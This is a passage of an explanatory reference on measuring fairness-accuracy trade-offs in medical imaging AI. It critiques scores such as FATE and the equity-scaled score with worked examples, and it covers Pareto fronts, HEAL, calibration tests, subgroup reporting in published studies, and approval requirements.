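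They recommend reweighting the baseline's training data towards the target's mix of groups before measuring how much accuracy is lost by making the model fairer. Reweighting all the way to the target's 30% minority share would make the model depend heavily on a few minority patients, so they use a weight between the training and target shares. They choose it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data.

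Reweighting the baseline could reverse a FATE score. Suppose that in the new region the ordinary baseline has 80% accuracy and a 12-point gap, and the mitigated model has 81% accuracy and a 9-point gap. The mitigated model's FATE score is +26. If a reweighted baseline reached 82.5% accuracy and an 8-point gap, the same model would score −14 against it. The correction assumes that only the group proportions change, which would not be true if the scanner changed. Asiaee and Aryan tested it on simulated data and on income and criminal-justice records, not on clinical data.

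### One model on two devices

Someone might also use FATE to score a move itself, with one model's results on the old device as the baseline and its results on the new device in place of the mitigated model. Xu and colleagues did not propose this use, and it gives absurd results for the glaucoma model that Tian and colleagues tested on two kinds of eye image from the same patients. With AUC as the measure of accuracy and the summed deviations by race as the gap, the calculation is:

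- Change in AUC: (0.537 − 0.803) ÷ 0.803 = −33%
- Change in summed deviations: (0.057 − 0.100) ÷ 0.100 = −43%
- FATE: −33 + 43 = +10

The score is positive even though the model had almost stopped working. A model that guessed at random for every patient would score even higher, at +62, because its deviations would be zero. The scores for sex and ethnicity are also positive (+47 and +19), but the deviations by sex are so small that rounding greatly affects that score.

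Part of the problem is that random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. If the first term uses AUC's margin above 0.5 instead, the fall is 88% and FATE is −45. That is more sensible, but a model that guessed at random would still score zero, the same as the original model.

Comparing two models on the same new device, which is FATE's intended use, avoids this mistake but can still produce a bad ranking. The next table applies the formula to outlines of the optic disc's rim on the new device's images, using Dice for accuracy and the summed deviations by race for the gap. The unadapted model is the baseline.

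| Method | Dice, Asian | Dice, Black | Dice, White | Summed deviations | FATE | Equity-scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.481 |
| DAFormer | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.329 | 0.018 | +3 | 0.326 |
| DAFormer with attention | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.018 | +43 | 0.521 |
| CBST | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.121 | −290 | 0.627 |

CBST produced the best outlines for all three groups but has by far the worst FATE. DAFormer produced the worst outlines for all three, yet its FATE of +3 is about the same as the baseline's, and rounding could change its sign. The unadapted baseline had a small gap between groups because its outlines were poor for everyone, and dividing by that gap makes any increase look enormous. This could easily happen at a new site, where the baseline may barely work.

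The problem is milder in the glaucoma results. IRM scores +109 relative to the unadapted model. Adding the attention module lowers the score to +66, even though the module raised the AUC of all three racial groups.

### The price of a gap in each score

The equity-scaled score did reflect the glaucoma model's collapse in performance, falling from 0.730 to 0.508. The two scores differ because they give very different weights to a gap between groups.

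In FATE, the baseline's accuracy divided by its gap sets how much lost accuracy a smaller gap can offset. For the glaucoma model, where the gap is measured as deviation, this ratio is 0.803 ÷ 0.100, so a one-point drop in deviation offsets a loss of 8 points of AUC. The deviations shrank by 4.3 points, enough to offset a loss of about 35 points, and AUC fell by 27.

If the deviations rise slightly, AUC must rise by that increase multiplied by the equity-scaled score to keep the score constant. Offsetting one point of deviation therefore took 0.73 points of AUC on the original images and 0.51 on the new ones. For any measure that runs from 0 to 1, it can't take more than one point. If the deviations had stayed at 0.100 after the change of device, the score would have been 0.488, so the smaller deviations added only 0.020.

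The equity-scaled score penalizes unequal accuracy so lightly that it can rise even when the gap between groups widens and the worse-served group loses accuracy. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the patients, and a new model raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% while accuracy in the smaller group slips from 70% to 69%. The gap more than doubles, from 10 points to 21, yet the equity-scaled score rises from 0.718 to 0.726. FATE would be −99, which shows that the gap has widened but obscures the large gain for most patients.

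### When a score rewards levelling down

Attempts to make models fairer often result in levelling down, which Ferrante and Echeveste compare to giving adults worse care because a model works less well for children. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (2024) tested several methods for reducing disparities by age, sex and assessment centre. Most of the models meant to reduce age or centre disparities had a lower AUC than the baseline, both overall and for the worst-served group. The age models did particularly badly, and only one method, SWAD, kept the overall AUC from falling.

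The next table shows the scores such models would get. It extends the earlier example, in which a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B and the groups are equal in size.

| Model | Group A | Group B | FATE | Equity-scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 80% | 0 | 0.773 |
| Group A falls to B's level | 80% | 80% | +94 | 0.800 |
| Both groups lose | 78% | 76% | +71 | 0.755 |
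| Group B gains | 90% | 84% | +42 | 0.821 |

FATE gives its lowest positive score to the only model that helps anybody. The equity-scaled score ranks that model first, but it also ranks the model in the second row above the baseline. A Pareto front of overall accuracy and gap would also include the second model, because it has the smallest gap, but would exclude the third.

When a model is more accurate for one of two groups, this kind of levelling down raises FATE. If the better-served group is a share *p* of the patients, each point of accuracy it loses lowers overall accuracy by *p* points and the gap by a full point. FATE then rises whenever the gap is smaller than overall accuracy divided by *p*, which is always true unless the model is wrong for everyone in the other group.

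Lowering group A's accuracy raises the equity-scaled score only if *p*, group A's share of patients, is smaller than the score itself. Lowering it to 80% therefore raises the score at a hospital where group A makes up half the patients but lowers the score where group A makes up 90%, even though the change to the model is the same.

*OxEnsemble* (2025) warns that levelling down can be fatal for patients and may not meet legal standards of fairness. It recommends minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for the performance of the worst-served group. Making another group's results worse doesn't help a model meet the floor, and a new hospital can check the floor without a baseline. If the floor is 80% accuracy in the two-hospital example, both models pass at the home hospital and fail at the new one, where accuracy for group B is 74% with the baseline and 67% with the mitigated model.

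A stricter standard, "fairness without harm", does not allow any group's performance to get worse. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) lists several ways to pursue it, including a method that passes some predictions to a human instead of making the model worse. By this standard, the mitigated model in the two-hospital example fails even at its original hospital, because group A loses 4.5 points.

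This standard is arguably too strict. Suppose a clinic has a fixed number of appointments, and its model finds 90 of 100 ill patients in group A but only 70 of 100 in group B. Reserving more appointments for group B might change these numbers to 83 and 75. The clinic would then find two fewer ill patients overall, but many people would accept that to help the group whose ill patients the model misses more often. The baseline also has no special moral status. If the developers had few records from group B and tuned the model mainly on group A, a ban on any loss to group A protects an advantage that came from their choices.

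An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute helps show when this argument applies. Training often favours the majority group, and fairness methods can then help recover the best performance available for each group. But the best achievable performance may differ between groups, for example because the disease is harder to detect in one of them. Standard methods can then equalise performance only by lowering it for the group that does better. A change of device could create this problem if the new images contain less information about the disease in one group.

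Making error rates equal is hard to justify in a clinic if nobody benefits. A patient whose cancer the model misses gains nothing when it also misses another patient's cancer. One could argue that unequal error rates still wrong a group because of how they arose, for example through neglect in collecting data, but collecting the missing data would be a better answer to that neglect.

The case for accepting lower accuracy for one group is therefore convincing only when the other group gains, and FATE does not show whether it did. If the two groups' accuracies start at 90% and 80%, a model that changes them to 87% and 82% has a FATE of +49. A model that changes them to 84.75% and 80% has the same score, although neither group gains.

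### Why the price of fairness depends on the patients

Even a perfectly fair comparison at one hospital may not describe the trade-off at another. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) proved a theorem that makes the reason precise.

A model that estimates every patient's risk exactly is most accurate if it flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. To flag the same share of two groups (demographic parity), it may need a threshold of 60% in one group and 40% in the other. It is then more likely to be wrong than right about patients whose risk lies between 50% and their group's threshold. For such a patient with risk η, the chance of a correct prediction falls by |2η − 1|. At a risk of 55%, for instance, it falls from 55% to 45%.

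Relaxing the fairness requirement moves the thresholds back towards 50%. The theorem gives the accuracy that this regains:

**accuracy with some gap allowed = accuracy with no gap + average of |2η − 1|**

The average covers all patients, but those whose decision stays the same contribute zero. The accuracy lost by making decisions fairer therefore depends on how many patients have risks between the thresholds and how far those risks are from 50%.

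In an invented example, two hospitals each have 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B. At both hospitals, group B has 30 patients with a 90% risk and 70 with a 10% risk. Group A has 30 patients with a 90% risk, 60 with a 10% risk, and ten whose risk is 55% at the first hospital and 75% at the second. Before any adjustment, both hospitals flag 40 patients in group A and 30 in group B. Each then closes the gap by no longer flagging those ten group A patients.

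| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the ten patients | 55% | 75% |
| Accuracy before | 88.25% | 89.25% |
| Accuracy after | 87.75% | 86.75% |
| Loss of accuracy | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Additional ill patients missed, on average | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| False alarms avoided, on average | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| FATE, demographic parity gap | +99 | +97 |

Closing the same gap reduces accuracy five times as much at the second hospital as at the first, but FATE hardly changes. If the second hospital kept the first one's thresholds, including the 55% cutoff for group A, it would flag the ten patients again. The mitigated model would then make the same decisions as the baseline, and the whole gap would return.

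Sakata and Fukuchi use the theorem to design a training method that moves patients' estimated risks close to the threshold that gives no gap. Relaxing the fairness requirement slightly then regains a lot of accuracy. They tested the method on face photographs and on income and criminal-justice records. Applying the theorem to a change of hospital is this reference's own extension, and it assumes the estimated risks are correct at both hospitals. A new scanner that distorts the scores would add errors that the theorem does not cover.

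The theorem also applies to a gap in sensitivity (FATE's EOpp1) or in the false-positive rate (EOpp0). It does not cover equalised odds, which requires both rates to match between the groups, and it holds only for two groups and a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### Costs outside the formulas

Accuracy gives a missed disease the same weight as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, a model that misses 10 ill patients and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones is 90% accurate, and so is a model that misses 40 and wrongly flags 60. If their fairness gaps are also equal, the two models have the same FATE score, even though the second misses four times as many ill patients.

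In the first section's scanner example, accuracy rose even though the model missed more ill patients in both groups. The equity-scaled score, calculated from accuracy, would rise from 0.90 to 0.91. FATE with a sensitivity gap could not be calculated here because its formula divides by the original gap, which was zero.

The chance that a flagged patient is ill can also change without affecting either part of FATE. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) consider a disease that becomes more or less common in one group but looks the same in the patients who have it. They prove that each group's sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUC then stay the same, but the chance that a flagged patient is ill can change by different amounts in different groups.

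Suppose a mitigated model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. At the original hospital, 10% of each group is ill, and a flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill. At the new hospital, the disease affects 10% of group A but only 2% of group B. Accuracy is still 90% in both groups, and EOpp0, EOpp1 and EOdd are still zero. But a flagged patient in group B now has only a 16% chance of being ill, so there are more than five false alarms for every true one. If the next step is a biopsy, these false alarms substantially harm group B.

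Under the same assumption, Asiaee and Aryan show that a hospital can use labelled source data and its own unlabelled data to estimate a model's accuracy and fairness gaps before it has any diagnoses of its own. A new hospital could therefore estimate FATE early. The method would not work if the new hospital's scanner changed how the disease looks.

AUC-based versions of FATE and the equity-scaled score also do not detect a loss of calibration, because AUC does not measure calibration, as the ovarian tumour model in the first section showed.

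The gaps are also absolute differences, so they do not show which group is worse off. Suppose two groups are the same size at both hospitals, and a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B at the original one. If those figures are reversed at the new hospital, overall accuracy, the gap and the equity-scaled score all stay the same. FATE would be zero, even though accuracy for group A had fallen by ten percentage points.

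## Reporting group results, trade-off curves or a single score

A hospital or journal that doesn't want to rely on FATE can ask for each group's results, a curve of the available trade-offs, or a different score. The choice matters because common fairness gaps lead to opposite conclusions about a pneumonia model published in July 2026. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text names a source. FATE scores are in hundredths, with λ set to 1.

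### One pneumonia model, two opposite verdicts

In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) used a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays to train an ordinary network to detect pneumonia. Men made up 57% of the training data. The researchers then trained a second version on batches with equal numbers of ill and healthy men and women, with a penalty for encoding the patient's sex.

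The test set had 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of each sex. Each version used one threshold for both sexes, chosen on separate data to maximise sensitivity plus specificity.

| | Men, ordinary | Men, fairness training | Women, ordinary | Women, fairness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 205 (82.0%) | 215 (86.0%) | 200 (80.0%) | 201 (80.4%) |
| False alarms | 55 (22.0%) | 63 (25.2%) | 73 (29.2%) | 69 (27.6%) |
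| AUC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |

The second version found ten more ill men but only one more ill woman. It also raised eight more false alarms in men and four fewer in women. The gap in sensitivity therefore grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, while the gap in the false-alarm rate shrank from 7.2 to 2.4 points.

Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 77.7% to 78.4%, which adds about 1 to FATE, and the rest of the score depends on the gap.

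| Fairness gap | Before | After | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.0 points | 5.6 points | −179 |
| False-positive rate | 7.2 points | 2.4 points | +68 |
| Both gaps added | 9.2 points | 8.0 points | +14 |
| The larger of the two | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | +23 |
| Both added with their signs, so that they can cancel | 5.2 points | 3.2 points | +39 |
| AUC | 0.045 | 0.026 | +43 |

Three of these rows are versions of equalised odds from the literature, with scores from 14 to 39. The version that allows cancelling scores highest of the three because, in it, men's growing advantage in sensitivity offsets their advantage in false alarms.

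The equity-scaled score has the same problem. It fell from 0.794 to 0.788 when calculated from sensitivity, even though the model found more ill patients of both sexes. It rose from 0.694 to 0.719 when calculated from specificity, even though men had more false alarms and overall specificity fell.

The AUC figures suggest that the model became slightly better at telling ill women from healthy ones, but no better at doing so for men. It detected more of the ill men but also raised more false alarms among men, as would happen if its threshold were lowered. For women, the improvement appeared mainly as fewer false alarms. A separate threshold for women might turn some of that improvement into more detections.

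These results are uncertain. The published intervals for the change in overall sensitivity and specificity imply that the sensitivity gap changed by between −1.5 and +8.7 points, and the false-positive gap by between −9.9 and +0.3 points. The FATE score of −179 is based on a difference of nine patients.

Haupt and colleagues also tried each technique separately. The penalty alone cut the AUC gap from 0.045 to 0.003, while the combination cut it only to 0.026 but had the highest overall AUC. The penalty alone would score much higher on FATE for the AUC gap unless it had severely reduced accuracy. The researchers chose the combination as their main model. Each gap has an interval of about 0.045 either way, so the data are too imprecise to show which approach is fairer.

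Haupt and colleagues say the choice of model depends on its use, since missed cases may matter most in triage, while false alarms matter more where they lead to extra scans, antibiotics or admissions. They don't describe their second model as fairer overall. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* gives the same caution in its text, but its headline mentions only the improvement.

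The study used a single dataset, so it can't show whether either gap would persist in other datasets. In heat maps of the image areas behind each prediction, the lungs had less weight for women (60.8%) than for men (64.7%). Breast shadows or body shape might explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this, and they warn that such maps are imprecise.

### Fronts with more than one fairness measure

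A Pareto front avoids choosing one gap in advance. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, present fairical, a software package that builds and compares such fronts. It works in four steps:

1. Developers produce many versions of a model, each with a different balance between accuracy and fairness.
2. The software measures every version on each objective, such as accuracy, the equalised-odds gap by sex and the same gap by race.
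3. It keeps only the versions on the Pareto front.
4. It summarises the front with five indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Hypervolume | How much of the space between the worst possible result and the ideal one the front covers |
| Relative number of points | How many versions are on the front, compared with the system that has the most |
| Share of points | The fraction of all versions tested that are on the front |
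| Uniformity | How evenly the front's points are spaced |
| Average spread | How much of each objective's range the front covers |

A radar chart shows the five indicators as the corners of a pentagon, and the area of the pentagon gives an overall score from 0 to 1. Özbulak and colleagues used this method to compare two systems on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | System 1 | System 2 | Hypervolume, 1 and 2 | Area, 1 and 2 |
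|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,164 retinal images, fairness by obesity | DenseNet | Vision transformer | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| 662 chest X-rays for tuberculosis, fairness by sex | DenseNet | Vision transformer | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| 3,300 glaucoma images, fairness by sex and race | Trained for fairness by sex | Trained for fairness by race | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.28, 0.35 |

The two measures give different rankings on the glaucoma images. System 1 has the larger hypervolume, but System 2 has the larger area because its front has more points, spaced more evenly. Özbulak and colleagues treat System 2 as the better one, although they call hypervolume the more reliable indicator. Hypervolume seems the better guide for a clinic, which will use one version of the model and gains little from having many mediocre ones to choose from.

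The pentagon's area also depends on the order of the indicators around the chart, because it is calculated by multiplying neighbouring values. In a later study that uses fairical, one model has an area of 0.29 when tested at nine settings and 0.27 when tested at 121. If the order were uniformity, number of points, hypervolume, spread and share of points, the areas would be 0.29 and 0.33, reversing the ranking. The area is therefore another single score with hidden weights. Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the indicators equally may be unsuitable.

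The individual versions are more informative than the indicators. On the glaucoma images, both systems included a version with no fairness gap, an accuracy of 54% and an F1 of 70%. A model that classified every patient as having glaucoma would produce these figures if 54% of the patients had it, and about 53% of the full dataset does. This version belongs on the front unless another also has no gap and is more accurate. A reader who sees only the indicators won't know that the fair end of the curve is probably useless.

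When a model moves to a new site, fairical could help because it can select the front on one set of patients and then measure the same versions on another. The retinal test did this with two parts of the same dataset. A hospital could use its own patients as the second set, which would reveal a failure like the one in the chest X-ray study, where models on the Boston front did worse than others elsewhere.

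### One model for the whole curve

Building a front usually requires training many models. *Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging*, the later study mentioned above, trains one network that takes two numbers along with each image, the weight on accuracy and the weight on equalised odds. Changing these numbers changes the network's behaviour without retraining.

The researchers trained the network with nine pairs of weights on the same glaucoma collection and then tested it with up to 121 pairs. They compared it with nine separately trained models for each of four network designs. The single network's hypervolume was 0.74 to 0.78, almost the same as the separate models' 0.77. Testing the vision transformer with 121 pairs instead of nine raised the number of points on the front from 4 to 14 but barely changed the hypervolume, so the extra points mostly filled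 in the existing curve.

As a control, the researchers replaced the fairness objective with a second copy of the accuracy objective. The results then formed a small cluster instead of a curve, so the trade-off came from the fairness objective and not merely from changing the input numbers.

At one setting that the researchers highlight, sensitivity was 83.3% for one sex and 82.7% for the other, and specificity was 66.7% for both. They show this setting among the test results for many settings and designs. If they chose it from those results, the gap between the sexes is probably this small partly by luck, and it could be larger in new patients.

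### How reliable an estimated front is

A front drawn from a limited number of patients is an estimate. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) work out how far it can be from the true front. They study a single linear model used for two groups in which the same inputs predict different outcomes. A planner picks a point on the front by choosing how much weight to give each group's error.

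With unlimited data, the planner would get exactly the chosen point, but a model fitted to limited data always has a higher weighted error than that point. The change in error can also differ between groups. One group's error may rise while the other's falls, so the fitted model may strike a different balance between them than the planner chose.

Their bound on the distance between the intended and actual results shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many patients from both groups. If the groups are similar, it is best to collect more data from the group with more weight and more varied inputs. If they are very different and the planner doesn't know how the inputs are distributed, roughly equal samples are better. These results are for one population, so they don't include the added error from moving to another hospital.

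Fallah and colleagues also plot the front with the two groups' errors as its axes, instead of overall accuracy and the gap. In the main case they study, every point on the front minimises some weighted average of the two errors. A model that makes both groups worse off can't be on it, which removes one form of levelling down. The model in the last section that lowered group A's accuracy to group B's level was on a front of accuracy and gap, but the baseline beats it when the axes are the groups' own results.

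*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the location of the front depends on the population, the decision-maker's aims and the fairness measure, whichever technique the developer uses. A new hospital changes the population, so the front can move. With some fairness measures, the front includes rules that select people with a lower chance of success ahead of those with a higher one. Outside medicine, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) found that the accuracy measure can also change which settings are on the front, so it reports two accuracy measures.

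In an intensive-care study that added data from other hospitals, Tan and colleagues saw no considerable trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy for individual groups. Adding data could improve or worsen both together. In such cases, a list of which additions helped is more useful than a curve of accuracy against fairness.

### Measures with a different aim

Under most of the measures so far, a smaller gap is better. Positive-sum fairness, like the no-harm standard in the previous section, allows a wider gap if a group gained and no group lost. The pneumonia model's wider gap in sensitivity is therefore acceptable, since sensitivity rose slightly for women and more for men. But the model fails on specificity because false alarms rose for men, even though the specificity gap shrank.

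A new version that finds ten more ill men but only one more ill woman than the last meets this standard, so women can fall further behind with every update. The standard works best as a check on whether a fairness method did harm, alongside a separate decision about how large a gap is tolerable.

In *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues at Google (2024) propose a measure that deliberately favours groups with worse health by testing whether a model works better for them. They rank the groups by health and by the model's performance, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and repeat this on many random resamples of the patients. The HEAL score is the share of resamples in which groups with worse health tend to get better performance.

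They applied it to a skin model, using 5,420 cases from US primary care and Australian skin-cancer clinics. They measured performance as the share of cases in which the model's top three diagnoses agreed with a panel of dermatologists.

| Grouping | Conditions | HEAL score |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | 92.1% |
| Age | All | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancers | 73.8% |

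The zero for age clearly signals a problem that an average over all patients would hide. The high scores are harder to interpret because HEAL measures how certain the ordering of the groups is, not how large the difference between them is. Suppose a model is right for 81% of patients of the sex with worse health and 80% of patients of the other sex. The score would be about 82% with 2,700 patients of each sex and 99.8% with 27,000 of each, although the difference in accuracy is one percentage point in both cases.

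Making the model worse for the healthier group also raises the HEAL score. The group with the worst health may differ between countries, so moving the model to another country can change which group it must perform better for to score well. Spitz and colleagues present HEAL as a complement to other fairness measures, which is a sensible use for it.

Calibration by subgroup measures whether a model's predicted risks are accurate for each group of patients. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the top three models from a melanoma-detection contest with 3,308 teams. The winning model had an AUC of 0.949 in the contest. They ran the models unchanged on the contest's 10,982 test images and on 603 images, 95 of them melanomas, from a New York cancer centre.

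Their test checks for subgroups with misleading risk estimates without needing a list of groups in advance. It uses part of the data to train models that predict where the estimates are wrong, and the rest to check whether those errors are real. If the errors exceed a chosen tolerance, at least one subgroup has misleading estimates. A second step shows which patient characteristics contribute most to the result.

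The contest models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies. The test's result also depended on which patient characteristics it included. A hospital that doesn't record skin type can't find a problem linked to it, and the New York data had too few patients with the three darkest skin types to test the models on those groups.

### The case for a single score

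A single score makes it possible to rank thousands of models without reading a table of group results for each one. The melanoma contest had more than 3,000 teams, and the chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models. A score also gives developers a target and discourages them from reporting accuracy alone.

Papers can report a single score alongside other results. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) calculates two FATE scores for models tested on 34,809 Stanford X-rays, one for the AUC gap and one for the equalised odds gap. It also reports the gaps themselves, along with balanced accuracy, AUC and F1. But these results don't show which of the eight patient groups, defined by sex, ethnicity and age, benefited.

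Critics object that a single score hides a value judgement. One reply is that anyone reading a table also has to weigh accuracy against fairness, and a formula at least makes the weights public. This is a good argument when somebody has chosen the weights, but it doesn't defend FATE well when λ is set to 1, because the size of the baseline's fairness gap then determines how much accuracy offsets a given change in fairness.

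*Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (Parikh and Feragen, 2026) describes a contest that ranks models by the average of their F1 scores for men and women. This average does not penalise unequal predictions, although the paper says it explicitly does. Scores of 90% and 70% have the same average as 80% and 80%. The formula gives both sexes equal weight however few women the data contain, which is a reasonable aim but not the same as penalising a gap between them.

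Another objection is that ratios become unstable when the baseline's gap is small. Using differences instead easily fixes this. For the pneumonia model, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the sensitivity gap by 3.6, so subtracting the increase in the gap from the increase in accuracy gives a score of −2.9 instead of −179. With the false-positive gap, the score is +5.5. The extreme value disappears, but whether the model scores as better or worse still depends on which gap is used.

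The remaining objection is that a FATE score has no clinical meaning. A score can have clinical meaning if it counts errors and weights each kind by how bad it is. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia. Among 1,000 men, the pneumonia model would find four more cases with fairness training than without it, and raise about 29 more false alarms. Men are better off with the training if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Among 1,000 women, the model would find slightly more cases and raise about 14 fewer false alarms, so women are better off however the two errors are weighted.

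The result of this calculation also depends on how common pneumonia is at the new hospital. If only one patient in 50 has it, missing a case would have to be about 39 times as bad as a false alarm for men to benefit. The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same, so gaps in those rates would not show this difference. Only a test at the new hospital can confirm that assumption.

A single score is therefore reasonable for narrowing a long list of candidates, as long as its designers chose the weights deliberately. For the final choice, each group's missed cases and false alarms are more useful. With two or three groups, these fit in a table no longer than the one at the start of this section.

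### What published studies report

Most studies don't include that table. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views of a fetus.

| What the study did | Studies, of 78 |
|---|---|
| Tested the model at a centre that supplied no training data | 27 (35%) |
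| Reported calibration | 19 (24%) |
| Used data from more than three ultrasound manufacturers | 18 (23%) |
| Compared results by characteristics of the mother | 11 (14%) |
| Reported the mothers' ethnicity | 9 (12%) |

In the studies with an outside test, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Five of the 11 fairness checks found significant gaps of more than five points, by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. No study decided in advance how large a gap would be acceptable. The review covers only studies that tried to explain their models' predictions or measure their uncertainty, so the figures may not represent the field.

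Reporting by group is not much better for commercial products. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of 252 radiology products. In 392 of the studies (72%), the researchers reported the make-up of their patients by sex, age or race, but they gave both the number of patients in each group and the model's results for that group in only 77 (14%). They gave both for race or ethnicity in only eight studies.

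Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report group results, and company sponsorship made no clear difference. Shannon Walston, the review's lead author, says in Osaka Metropolitan University's press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), that the problem needs effort from everyone, from researchers to regulators.

Walston and colleagues show that average sensitivity can be high even when sensitivity for one group is much lower. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were women, their sensitivity would be 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. If a group makes up 14% of patients, overall sensitivity could be 86% even if the product missed every case in that group. These calculations assume that each group has the same share of the ill patients as of all patients. Such extremes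 are unlikely, but the published averages don't rule them out.

### What approval requires

Walston and colleagues explain that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a European CE mark, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also don't have to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

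The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk medical devices, which according to AuntMinnieEurope cover data governance, accuracy, risk management, human oversight, documentation and monitoring after a product goes on sale. The Act does not require hospitals to audit every system by sex, so it may still be up to each hospital whether to check a model's group results.

Researchers have their own standards, such as TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. The fetal ultrasound studies followed a median of 64% of the checklist. It can show that a study left out group results, but not what those results were.

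*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that the official documents for products approved in Japan gave buyers no results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Three products (15%) had results by scanner manufacturer. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. These figures don't show whether the difference between scanners was the same for men and women.

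Evidence about how devices affect patients' health is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices cleared by the FDA up to December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies of patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

A hospital can run its own test, but it needs a lot of patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that, for a tuberculosis model with a sensitivity near 90%, a hospital would need 139 ill patients of each sex to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points. If one patient in ten is ill, that is about 2,800 patients in total. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may have been too small.

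Comparing the sexes takes more patients. With 139 ill patients of each sex, the difference in sensitivity has a margin of about seven points, too wide to establish a gap like the pneumonia model's 5.6 points. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 770 ill patients of each sex, or roughly 15,400 patients in total. Most hospitals could not collect that many quickly after replacing a scanner, so they would have to pool results with others that use the same equipment, or accept that they can detect only large gaps.
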